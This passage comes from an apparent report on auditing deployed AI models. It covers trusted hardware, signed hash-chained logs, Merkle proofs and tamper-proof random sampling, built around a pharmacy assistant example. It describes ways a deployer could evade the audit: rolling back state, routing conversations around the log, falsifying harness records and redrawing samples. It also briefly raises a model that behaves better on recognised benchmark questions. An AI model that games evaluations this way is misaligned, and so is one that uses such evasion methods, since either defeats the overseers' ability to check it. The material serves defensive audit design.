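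In simulated tasks with three open models, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. A separate AI model that judged whether disclosures of personal data complied with privacy law was less reliable. It blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful ones. The attestation proves which judge gave each verdict and what information it received, but an auditor has to test the judge's accuracy separately.

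This checking and recording added less than 1% to the running time of tasks that took from about 3 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. That figure doesn't include the overhead of running the models in a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues put at less than 7% based on earlier benchmarks. Their threat model also excludes physical attacks on the machine, which is a serious omission when the audited party owns it.

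### Saving the state and detecting an old copy

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, but the audit software has to keep its signing key, draw secret and record count for months. The usual solution is sealed storage. The hardware derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the program's measurement. The software encrypts its state with this key and saves the file on the deployer's ordinary disk. Only the same program on the same chip can decrypt the file. In a cloud service, a key server can instead hold the decryption key and release it only to a TEE that passes attestation.

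A security fix changes the software's measurement, so the new version can no longer open the old file. Some systems avoid this by tying the key to the software's publisher instead of the measurement. Any version the publisher has signed can then open the file, so the deployer must not be the publisher, or it could sign a version that reveals the secrets.

Sealing prevents the pharmacy from reading or editing the file, but not from restoring an old copy. Suppose the software saves its state on Monday evening with the record count at 48,000. On Tuesday the assistant gives its bad advice in conversation 48,211. The pharmacy shuts down the machine, deletes Tuesday's files and restores Monday's. The old file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the software resumes at 48,001 and later gives the number 48,211 to a harmless conversation. Every signature is valid, so unless the auditor already holds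 the original record or a later count, she cannot tell that anything is missing.

A monotonic counter can expose this kind of rollback. It is a hardware component whose value can go up but never down, even after a loss of power. Each time the software saves its state, it increases the counter and writes the new value into the sealed file. If Monday's file contains the value 730 and the hardware counter stands at 731, the mismatch shows that a newer file existed. The software can report this to the auditor, but the counter cannot restore the missing records.

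O'Gara and colleagues discuss such counters for AI chips, mainly to track computing use and licences. They note that flash memory can keep the value without power but is slow to write and wears out with frequent updates, and that a deployer may cut the power while the chip is saving a new value. They suggest saving at intervals, with a capacitor to power one last save if the electricity fails.

If the pharmacy's software saves its state and raises the counter only after every 100 conversations, a well-timed power cut could erase as many as 99 of them without causing a mismatch. The software could prevent this by sending each signed record to the auditor before the customer gets her reply. An accidental crash can also cause a mismatch, so the auditor needs a rule for investigating mismatches.

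### Sokolov's test on an emulated chip

An auditor also needs to know that a particular result came from the attested system. Sokolov tested a way to link the two with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that measures software and signs the measurements but does not isolate a running program. His method hashes the recorded outcome of an AI agent's action with the verifier's nonce and includes the hash in the statement the TPM signs. One TPM register holds a value that represents the AI model.

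He ran four cases:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Correct software values and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different value in the model's register, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested: the signature is valid but the measurement does not match |
| An old statement in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine statement | Rejected |

The swapped model is the most useful case for an auditor because the agent's own log looks in order and only the register value shows that something has changed.

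However, the TPM was a software emulator on a single workstation, so the experiment provides no evidence that real hardware would resist a dishonest owner. The value for the model was a stand-in, not the hash of an actual model file, and the agent's record was synthetic. The verifier was a minimal program that did not check a manufacturer's endorsement. The four cases show that the protocol's logic works, which is all Sokolov claims for them.

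He also notes that, even on real hardware, an auditor couldn't confirm an outcome by repeating the calculation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may reply differently to the same message. The signed statement can still show that the outcome belongs to a particular system state.

### Running a benchmark audit inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete prototype for a model provider and an auditor who do not trust each other. The provider wants to keep its model secret, and the auditor wants to keep her test questions secret because the provider could train the model to pass the test.

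Each party checks the TEE's attestation, then encrypts its material and sends it. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result that includes hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a user can connect to a TEE that loads a model only if the model's hash matches the published one. This would stop a platform from answering the audit truthfully and then swapping its model, which Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues assumed it could do in their 2024 proof.

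The design has six security goals:

- **Model verifiability:** the attestation identifies the model's weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** each result belongs to an approved version of the audit.
- **Confidentiality:** the model and the test data stay secret.
- **Transparency:** anyone can inspect the public software and rebuild it.
- **Statelessness:** nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
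- **Output verifiability:** users can confirm that a reply came from the audited model.

A stateless system also avoids the rollback problem, because it has no old state to restore. A system that records real traffic for months can't be stateless, because it has to keep those records.

The researchers built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for cloud servers. The enclaves had no access to a GPU. The researchers ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared the enclave with ordinary servers and a GPU. Text length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

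| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary server with the same number of cores and, at the table's prices, about 48 times as much as the GPU. The 21.7-fold cost over GPU inference that the paper reports is for an ordinary server, not the enclave. If the pharmacy's 100,000 conversations averaged 500 tokens each, running them would cost about $2,900 in the enclave and $60 on the GPU. At the measured speed, one enclave would need more than 300 days to run them.

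Most of this gap comes from the lack of a GPU. The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary server with the same number of cores, and its cost doubled because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a protected GPU to cost as little as five times the unprotected price. Cai and colleagues measured much smaller losses on a single NVIDIA H100 with another 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced total output by about 3% and delayed the first token by 16%. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%.

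The prototype also requires both parties to trust Amazon, which makes the TEE and runs the servers. They could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' hardware and choose which result to believe, but every extra copy gives an attacker another chance to steal the model or the questions. The design does not help if the model recognises benchmark questions and behaves better on them. The auditor needs a sample of real traffic to detect this.

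### What is available in 2026

Intel and AMD sell processors that can protect an entire virtual machine, the three largest cloud companies rent out protected machines, and NVIDIA offers confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. There is less evidence about protecting very large models. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model, though that may have changed. The largest model in the KNOX tests had 14 billion parameters, small enough for one GPU. Neither those tests nor Cai's show the overhead of protecting a model that needs several.

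AI companies document little use of this hardware in the services they sell to developers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of four vendors in a paper dated September 2026:

| Company | Protected computing in its documentation |
|---|---|
| Google | Protected cloud machines and an attestation service, but no protected execution in its service for running Gemini and partner models |
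| Amazon | Nitro Enclaves, but no protected execution in Bedrock, its service for running AI models |
| Anthropic | No confidential inference |
| OpenAI | No confidential inference |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes how to design a confidential service, but it is not evidence that Anthropic runs one. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning, which lets their own systems recognise the text when a customer sends it back. An outside auditor can't use these signatures to prove where a reply came from.

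Ansari estimates that vendors could offer attested inference within two or three years, and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Certificates that tie each reply to its input, model and hardware are roughly five to ten years away by the same estimate.

None of these sources describes a deployed system that combines protected recording, random sampling and thresholds with signed release to an auditor. KNOX and Attestable Audits are research prototypes that cover some of these parts, and neither samples real traffic. Such a system may still exist, since Ansari looked at only four vendors and a company could run one without publishing the details.

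## Signed records, and the interactions they leave out

Software inside the protected boundary can sign a record of every conversation it handles. The auditor needs those records to be unchanged (integrity) and to cover every conversation in the audited period (completeness). Signatures and hashes protect integrity well but do much less for completeness, because a set of genuine records can still leave out the conversations that matter.

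### What goes into a record

The record of the dizzy customer's conversation might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Logger and record number | Logger 1, number 48,211 | To notice a missing record |
| Time | Tuesday, 14:32:07 | To place the conversation in the audited period |
| Hashes of the message and the reply | 9be2…, 41d7… | To check that a transcript is the original |
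| Model version | Hash of the model and its instructions | To know which system replied |
| Detector version and anomaly score | Version 3, 0.62 | To repeat the scoring |
| Threshold version | Version 7, set at 0.80 | To see why the software did not flag it |
| Previous chain value | a13e | To link the record to the one before |
| Signature | Made with the protected key | To confirm that the approved software wrote it |

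The record contains only hashes of the text, so the transcript can stay in a separate encrypted file until the draw selects it. Each hash needs a salt, because without one a short reply would be easy to guess from its hash.

The auditor's program has to hash exactly the same bytes as the logging software, or honest records will fail the check. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) therefore specifies a record format down to the byte. A record that contains the same field twice, such as two thresholds, is invalid because one program might read the first value and another the last.

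An assistant that can also place orders or send emails needs more fields in its records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed as a result. It also records the sources the agent read, the code versions and who delegated the task. Abak puts the decision, the instruction, the execution and the effect in separate records, because a decision to block an order doesn't prove that the order stopped.

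Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for AI agents lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not details such as its recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent sent an email, but not to whom.

### A chain of three records

A signature protects a single record. To protect the sequence, the software can link the records in a hash chain:

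new chain value = hash(record, previous chain value).

Here are three records with invented chain values, shortened to four characters. Real ones usually have 64.

| Record | Subject | Previous value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,210 | Opening hours | 77d0 | a13e |
| 48,211 | Advice to halve a tablet | a13e | 5c92 |
| 48,212 | Home delivery | 5c92 | e08b |

If the pharmacy edits record 48,211 to remove the advice, its chain value changes from 5c92 to, say, 1f47. Record 48,212 still contains 5c92, so the link breaks. Deleting record 48,211 or swapping it with its neighbour also breaks a link.

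A deployer with the signing key could hide the edit by recalculating all the later values and signing the records again. Keeping the key inside the boundary prevents this, but the pharmacy can still delete records 48,211 and 48,212 together. The remaining records still form a valid chain that ends earlier. An auditor who already holds the latest value, e08b, can see that the log ends before reaching it.

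### A tree for checking a sample

A chain is inconvenient for an auditor who wants to check only a few records. To confirm that record 48,211 leads to the latest value, she has to recalculate the chain through every later record. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With a fourth record added, and the four labelled A to D, the software calculates:

AB = hash(hash of A, hash of B)

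CD = hash(hash of C, hash of D)

root = hash(AB, CD).

The auditor holds only the root. To prove that B, the tablet advice, is in the tree, the pharmacy sends her B, the hash of A, and CD. She hashes B, combines the result with the hash of A to get AB, combines that with CD, and compares the answer with her root. For a tree of 100,000 records she needs 17 extra hashes, or about half a kilobyte.

The software in Beshane (2026), *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds and checked one proof in about 4 microseconds. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the software repeats the last one to complete the pair. This gives the records A, B, C the same root as A, B, C, C, so the software signs the number of records as well as the root.

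The auditor's ability to detect an alteration depends on what she holds:

| Alteration | Chain only, signing key inside the boundary | Auditor also holds the latest chain value | Auditor holds the Merkle root and checks one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | Detected | Detected | Detected if she checks that record |
| Delete a record from the middle | Detected | Detected | Detected if she asks for that record |
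| Swap two records | Detected | Detected | Detected if she checks either one |
| Delete the latest records | Not detected | Detected | Detected if she asks for one of them |
| Never write the record | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two structures. Their software builds a Merkle tree for each batch of records and chains the roots, so a missing batch also breaks a link. In tests on simulated agent activity, the complete system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. Perfect detection is expected from the mathematics, so this result mainly shows that the program works as designed. The system added a median of 48 microseconds per event. Guaranteeing that every event reaches the recorder is explicitly outside the design's scope.

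### Why someone else must hold the latest value

If the pharmacy keeps the only copy of the latest chain value, it can shorten the log and present an earlier value as the latest. To prevent this, someone outside the deployer's control stores or signs a statement of the chain's current value, called a checkpoint.

In Abak's format, an independent witness signs a checkpoint containing the chain's identity and length, the number and value of its latest record, and the time. The pharmacy could control both its own signing key and the witness's, so a different key doesn't make the witness independent, and the auditor has to decide which witnesses she accepts. A checkpoint shows that the log has lost nothing up to the record it lists, but it cannot protect later records.

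The witness could be the auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root on a blockchain for every 100 events, at a measured cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The pharmacy and its auditor can agree on one in advance, so they have little need for a blockchain.

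Auditors who examine the same deployer should also compare checkpoints. After a rollback, the software could continue the log with different entries, and the deployer could show each auditor a different valid history.

### Saving the record before sending the reply

Suppose the software sends the customer her reply before it saves the record. If the power fails in between, she has the advice but the log has no record of it.

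Beshane built a prototype to measure the overhead of preventing this. For each decision, his software returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record has reached permanent storage. In the fastest setting, the operating system may still be holding the record in memory, so the receipt marks it as not durable. In the safer settings, the software waits until the record is on disk before returning the receipt.

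| Setting | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record, no wait for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Wait for the disk each time | 16 ms | about 242 |

These figures come from one Apple computer running four threads and cover only the record-keeping. The pharmacy could easily accept this performance, since a customer wouldn't notice 16 milliseconds, and at 242 requests a second the system could save the whole period's 100,000 records in about seven minutes.

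A much busier service would need several loggers, each with its own counter and chain. Adding threads did not raise the rate, because the software saves records one at a time to keep them in order. With several loggers, the auditor would have to know how many exist, because losing an entire logger leaves no gap in the others' numbers.

If Beshane's software can't save a record, it stops accepting requests instead of skipping the record, so a full disk would take the pharmacy's assistant offline. A crash after the software saves a record but before it sends the reply has a milder effect, leaving advice in the log that the customer never received.

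Waiting until each record is saved to disk protects it from crashes, but the pharmacy owns the disk and can delete the record. To protect against the pharmacy, the software can wait until the auditor's server confirms that it has the record. The assistant then stops working whenever that server is unavailable, so the pharmacy and the auditor need to agree on a backup.

### Why a perfect log can still be incomplete

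Zhao proves that no signature or hash chain can rule out omissions from a log that the audited party writes. In his model, the audited party may leave actions out of the log but never invents any. An independent party, such as the operator of an email gateway, accurately records whatever passes through its system. The auditor can find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and her method is sound if she is never wrong when she finds a claim supported or contradicted.

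The proof compares two possible histories that produce the same records. In the pharmacy's case, the first history has three conversations that all follow the rule. The second has the same three and a fourth that the pharmacy never logs, in which the assistant tells a customer to halve her tablets. The log, its signatures and its latest chain value are identical in both. A checkpoint with an outside witness is identical too, because it covers only the records the pharmacy submitted.

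An auditor who sees only this log must reach the same verdict for both histories. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. A better signature would not help, because the histories differ only in something the pharmacy never signed.

Proving a violation is easier than proving compliance. One authentic record of bad advice proves that the pharmacy broke the rule, but to prove that it never did, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation.

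Even an independent record may not show whether an agent's signed log is complete. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, the signed log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments, while the gateway's log has four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth, or a person might have used the account. The auditor cannot tell which without another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the email.

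A protected boundary changes one premise of the proof. The attested software writes the log, so the pharmacy cannot make the software leave out a conversation it handles. But the pharmacy may be able to route a conversation to another server. If it can, the same log could result from an honest history or a dishonest one, so the proof still applies.

### The 28 falsified logs

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in which an agent's own hash chain exposed none of 28 false records and an outside log exposed all of them. *Hearsay* is a study of harnesses, the programs that connect an AI model to its tools and record what it does.

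The researchers modified aider, a coding harness, so that it falsified its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In the other 14 it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that all the software tests had passed. The harness then hashed the false record, and the hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This was bound to happen, because a hash chain protects whatever the harness puts into it. The experiment demonstrates the argument but adds little evidence about how often logs are wrong.

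The outside log, or ledger, recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. A script compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record had been invented or edited.

The researchers knew what they had falsified in the 28 runs, so they also tried harder tests:

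| Test | False records detected | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its own record | 28 of 28 | None of 28 |
| New records from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with another company's model, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | None of 84 |

The single false alarm among the 115 new records makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had written some of the exceptions after seeing those records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the script flagged 37. The last test is therefore the best guide to how the method would work in practice.

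Reading the records was a poor substitute for checking the ledger. Two AI models judged whether each aider record was a faithful account, and neither could tell when a reply was missing. One model doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. The other doubted 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

Some records were incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool request per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, replies were missing for this reason or because the harness had rejected an invalid request. The saved records still looked orderly and contained nothing false.

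A ledger of model traffic also fails if the harness gives the model false information. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the messages in the ledger contained the false result. But the ledger also held the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to alter.

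The main problem with using this method for an audit is that it assumes the ledger's operator is honest, and in the pharmacy's case the operator would be the pharmacy itself. Dai and colleagues address this by obtaining the model provider's copies of 708 calls. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and comparing the harness's records with the copies gave the same findings. A pharmacy that rents its model from another company could let the auditor make the same comparison, although she would need to know about every account the pharmacy uses. A deployer that runs its own model has no outside copy to compare.

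### Closing the routes around the log

One remedy is to make the protected software the only path to the model. Dai and colleagues did this in the last test by confining each harness to a network whose only exit was the ledger's recording software. In 84 runs, no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded. But Dai and colleagues controlled that network, so the result may not carry over to the pharmacy, which controls its own.

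The model's developer could instead encrypt the model and release the key only to a TEE that passes attestation. That works if the pharmacy has no other copy and does not switch to a different model. A free downloadable model might answer questions about tablets well enough for the pharmacy to use it instead.

Sequence numbers help only after a conversation has reached the counter that assigns them. If 90 of the pharmacy's 100,000 conversations go to a second server, the protected log runs from 1 to 99,910 without a gap. To detect that 90 are missing, the auditor needs a total from another source.

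That total could come from a messaging company that carries the chats, or from a recording device on the network. Zhao recommends comparing the two logs in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did. The comparison works only if every conversation passes through the outside party and the deployer cannot influence that party's records. If both logs share an identifier for each conversation, the comparison can show which conversations are missing as well as how many.

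The auditor also needs a rule for conflicting or missing evidence. In another of Zhao's examples, a company lost the log that would have shown whether a person had approved an email. Zhao calls the email's status undecidable, because the person may have approved it even though no surviving record shows this. The FRC's rule is stricter and counts a missing item as a deviation. Zhao's approach is fairer when the auditor wants to accuse the company of a particular violation, but the FRC's is safer for estimating a rate.

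### Receipts signed by the other side

A service that an AI agent contacts can also keep the independent record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service signs a receipt for each request. If the pharmacy's assistant orders tablets from a wholesaler, for example, the wholesaler signs a receipt containing the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and adds it to a public log based on a Merkle tree. Neither the agent nor the company operating it has the wholesaler's key, so they cannot forge a receipt.

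Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, and each receipt was 467 bytes. The tests used a simulated public log and did not measure network delays.

Sello is designed for an owner who distrusts the company running the agent. In the pharmacy audit, the owner and the operator are the same company, so the wholesaler would have to encrypt the receipts for the auditor instead. The auditor could count the receipts for a known access token even without reading them, because each receipt carries a public hash of the token the agent used. The pharmacy could avoid this count by using a token the auditor doesn't know.

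Receipts also have to reach the auditor. A public log can prove that it contains a receipt, but not that it has returned every receipt matching the auditor's search. It could return ten out of twenty, and all ten would pass the checks. Figuera suggests downloading the entire log, publishing each receipt in several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. He also recommends that services reply first and publish the receipt in the background. This makes replies faster, but a crash could lose the receipt before it is published.

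The method has bigger limits. A service could collude with the deployer, and an agent that contacts no outside service produces no receipts. For example, the assistant contacts no wholesaler when it advises halving a tablet, so that advice leaves no receipt. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

### Who rejects an unsigned reply?

For a chat reply, the outside party is the customer. If her app refused to display any reply without a valid signature, the pharmacy could not answer her from an unrecorded server. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) relies on a similar check to prove "TEE completeness".

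Nagaraj considers a company whose model keeps learning after approval. Reporting a large change could force the company to stop using the model until a review is complete, so the company has a reason to run a hidden model beside the reported one and blend their answers. He proposes training the model and generating its replies inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs each output and each change to the model.

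The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The TEE is secure and measures the model correctly.
- Every output presented to the validator, who plays the auditor's role, carries the TEE's signature, and an unsigned output is rejected.
- Nobody changes an output between the TEE and the person who receives it.

The hidden model cannot produce a valid signature if it runs outside the TEE, and its changes appear in the signed record if it runs inside. Nagaraj concludes that the company cannot serve the blended answers without being detected.

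The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the second assumption, which covers only outputs presented to the validator. The auditor's problem is the outputs that nobody shows her. The pharmacy's customers see the replies in an app that the pharmacy wrote. If the app displays unsigned replies, nobody rejects them, because a customer cannot check a signature by eye.

An independent company could write the app or a separate program that checks it. The auditor could also pose as a customer and verify that each reply has a signature and a matching record. If 90 of 100,000 conversations bypass the log at random, 1,000 test conversations have about a 59% chance of including at least one. That chance falls to zero if the problem occurs only in an old version of the phone app that the auditor never uses, or if the pharmacy recognises her and logs all her conversations.

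Real customers can help by keeping their signed replies. Beshane notes that someone with a signed receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record. A customer with an unsigned reply can report that the signature was missing, but a screenshot doesn't prove that the pharmacy sent the reply.

The third assumption also leaves a gap. The pharmacy could change a signed reply after it leaves the boundary, and an app that ignores signatures would display the new text. Nagaraj recommends using secret test questions and having the auditor examine the answers that users actually receive. He sees attestation and these tests as complementary.

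When a deployer uses a model internally, no outsider receives the outputs, so there is no customer to complain, no wholesaler to sign a receipt and no messaging company to count the traffic. Suppose the pharmacy runs a model overnight to suggest changes to patients' doses, and its own staff act on the suggestions. If the model runs outside the boundary, its outputs are unsigned, but only the pharmacy sees them and it has no reason to reject them. Nagaraj's proposition doesn't cover these outputs, because nobody presents them to the validator.

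An outside party could sometimes check that the deployer recorded an interaction. An insurer, for instance, could refuse to pay for a changed prescription without a signed record of how the pharmacy arrived at it. Where no outside party has that leverage, the auditor has to look for unrecorded use directly, by finding out which models the deployer has and what its computers are running.

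## Drawing a sample that nobody can choose

A deployer that knows which records the reviewer will read could clean up only those. To prevent this, an audit can require the deployer to lock its records before drawing the sample, then draw it using a random value that did not exist when the deployer locked the records. The audit also needs a rule about how many times the deployer may repeat this process.

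### From commitment to verified sample

NoCherry, the protocol that Karamuk and colleagues published in November 2026, lets outsiders check that the deployer kept to this order. It needs no protected hardware. The random value comes from drand, a randomness beacon, which is a public service that issues random values on a schedule. A coalition of 15 independent organisations runs drand, and the version that NoCherry relies on issues a value every three seconds.

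Suppose the pharmacy has 100,000 conversations from October and the auditor wants to sample 1% of them:

1. **Commit.** The pharmacy hashes each conversation with a salt, lists the 100,000 results and signs the list. The signed file also states the number of items, the sampling rate, the method of selection and the number of the beacon's current round, say 5,000,000.
2. **Register.** The pharmacy sends the file to several servers run by different organisations. Each server notes the time of arrival on its own clock. The servers see only commitments, never a conversation.
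3. **Wait.** The draw uses the value from two rounds later, number 5,000,002, which appears between three and six seconds after the pharmacy signs. A server must refuse any file that arrives less than a second before that value is due.
4. **Select.** For each conversation, a public formula turns the beacon value, the file's hash and the conversation's commitment into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.01, the conversation is in the sample. Each server signs a receipt with the arrival time, the beacon value and the selection.
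5. **Open.** The pharmacy hands over the selected conversations and their salts.
6. **Verify.** The auditor checks the signatures, the arrival times and the beacon value, repeats the selection, and hashes each conversation again to see that it matches its commitment.

The auditor can do the last step without contacting the servers, so it can still check the evidence if they shut down. On a laptop, checking a receipt for 100,000 items took less than a quarter of a second. The pharmacy keeps the other 99% of its conversations private, although repeated audits of the same records would reveal more of them.

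In this item-by-item method the size of the sample varies a little, and the chance of drawing at least one of k bad items is the familiar 1 − (1 − p)^k. NoCherry can instead use the beacon value to shuffle the list and take exactly m of the n items. The chance is then

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no bad item.

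Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and a random sample contains 100 items. The sample leaves out 900 items, so the probability that the first bad item is left out is 900/1,000. If it is, the probability for the second is 899/999, and so on down to 891/991 for the tenth. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.35 chance that the sample misses all ten bad items, and therefore a 0.65 chance that it contains at least one.

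### Whom the auditor still has to trust

Karamuk and colleagues state five assumptions. Three are standard in cryptography: nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, nobody can forge a signature, and the formula's output looks random to anyone who fixed the inputs before the beacon value existed.

The other two concern people. The number of beacon operators who collude must stay below a set limit, because a large enough group could work out future values early. And at least one of the servers the auditor relies on must report the arrival time to within a second. If every one of those servers helped the pharmacy, they could accept its file after the draw and sign an earlier time, and no receipt would show the true one. The auditor therefore names the servers in advance and demands a receipt from each, so that one honest server is enough.

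The protocol does not show that the committed list is complete. Checking completeness still requires the outside totals and cross-checks that a log needs anyway.

### Five hidden attempts

The beacon stops the pharmacy from choosing its sample, but the pharmacy can still enter the draw more than once. It could reorder the list, or change only the salts, to make a second file for the same conversations. The new file has a different hash, so the same beacon value gives it a different sample. The pharmacy could register five such files and show the auditor only the one whose sample shows the fewest problems.

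With honest reporting, the sample catches a bad item with probability P. With g hidden attempts, the pharmacy is caught only if every one of its samples contains a bad item, which has probability P^g. Its chance of escape is therefore 1 − P^g. For 1,000 items and a sample of 100:

| Attempts | Chance of escape with 10 bad items | Chance of escape with 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.0045 |
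| 2 | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.022 |

If the pharmacy has ten violations to hide, a single random sample will probably include at least one, but with five attempts the pharmacy can probably get a sample that includes none. Five attempts help much less when there are fifty violations, because nearly every sample then contains at least one.

Repeated attempts also undermine deterrence. Suppose a company gains G if a single bad item escapes the audit and loses R if the audit catches it. Cheating has no expected profit when the chance of detection is at least G/(G + R). At a 10% sampling rate, the penalty therefore has to be at least nine times the gain. If the company can secretly draw five samples and choose among them, the audit catches the item only when all five include it. The chance of that is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so the penalty would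 have to be at least 99,999 times the gain. No regulator could rely on a penalty that large, so the auditor has to limit the number of attempts.

### One name for each audit

NoCherry gives each audit a name that the auditor and deployer agree on beforehand. The name consists of the deployer's public key, a label and a sequence number, such as the pharmacy's key, "dose advice" and 10 for October. Each server registers only one file under a given name. The auditor accepts a result only if every server she specified has signed a receipt for the same file. If the pharmacy sends one file to some honest servers and a different file under the same name to others, neither file gets a full set of receipts.

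The pharmacy could still abandon a draw. It sees its sample as soon as the beacon value appears, before the auditor has seen any receipt. If the sample looks bad, it could say that one of the servers never responded and ask to start again under a new name. The auditor therefore asks each server directly what it holds under the old name. If any server has a file there with the pharmacy's signature, that file counts as the audit, and the pharmacy fails unless it can produce all the receipts and the selected conversations. The auditor allows a new name only if every server replies and none has such a file.

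The pharmacy might also complete the registration and then claim to have lost an awkward transcript, or commit to a hash with no conversation behind it. NoCherry reports any selected item that the deployer cannot open, and Karamuk and colleagues recommend counting such an item as a failure, following the auditing rule on missing documents. It then counts the same as a violation in the detection formulas.

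These rules work only if the auditor insists on them. Anyone can create a new signing key for free, so the auditor has to tie the key to the legal entity she is auditing. The servers must also list every file they hold. Karamuk and colleagues suggest a public log of all registrations, which would expose a server that omits one, but they have not built it.

### How often an honest registration fails

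The drawback of the strict rule on abandoned draws is that a genuine fault at one server fails the audit. Karamuk and colleagues ran three servers on a local testbed with the live beacon, and their results give some idea of how often this could happen.

The first test compared what happens with and without a round number fixed by the file. Without one, each server used the next beacon value after the file arrived, so servers could use different values if the file reached one just before a new value and another just after it. With artificial delays of up to three seconds between the servers, this happened in 211 of 420 trials, and the servers drew different samples in 208 of those. When the file fixed the round number, the servers that accepted it never disagreed in 630 trials.

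The servers did refuse many files, accepting 807 of 1,890 submissions in those 630 trials, but the researchers had deliberately delayed most of the refused files. Among files sent without that delay, acceptance depended on how the sender found the current round. A sender that asked a public relay for the beacon's latest value often got an old one, and the servers accepted only 70% of its submissions. When the sender also consulted its own clock, they accepted 97%. Even then, all three servers accepted the file in only 126 of 140 trials, and the failures occurred when the artificial delay between servers was 2.5 or 3 seconds.

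A pharmacy could therefore plausibly blame a slow server. Using a later beacon round would give the file more time to arrive, and an audit covering a month of conversations can wait a few more minutes. The tests did not measure internet delays or clock drift. Nobody has used the current version in production. Its planned first use is a video benchmark in which each invited institution runs one node and so has only one identity.

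### Dice in public

Election officials in several US states already commit to a set of records before drawing a sample to check. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and keep adding ballots until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has a preset minimum chance of leading to a full hand count. Colorado requires that chance to be at least 95% for statewide contests in its main type of audit.

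The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires counties to submit their ballot records before the random draw. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county hashes and uploads its ballot manifest, a list of where every ballot is stored. Most counties also upload the voting system's record of how it read each ballot. On the thirteenth day, the Secretary of State holds a public meeting where randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at least 20 times. The digits form the seed, a starting number that a published program uses to generate the whole selection. The state publishes the seed immediately and the list of selected ballots the same day, so anyone can check the selection by rerunning the program.

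The dates matter because, as *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) explains, someone who had the seed before officials fixed the order of the ballots might be able to arrange the stacks so that the selected ballots supported a false result. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for auditing individual ballots without revealing how anyone voted, says officials should choose the seed only once. Like NoCherry's one-name rule, this protects against repeated draws, but here the people watching the dice enforce it.

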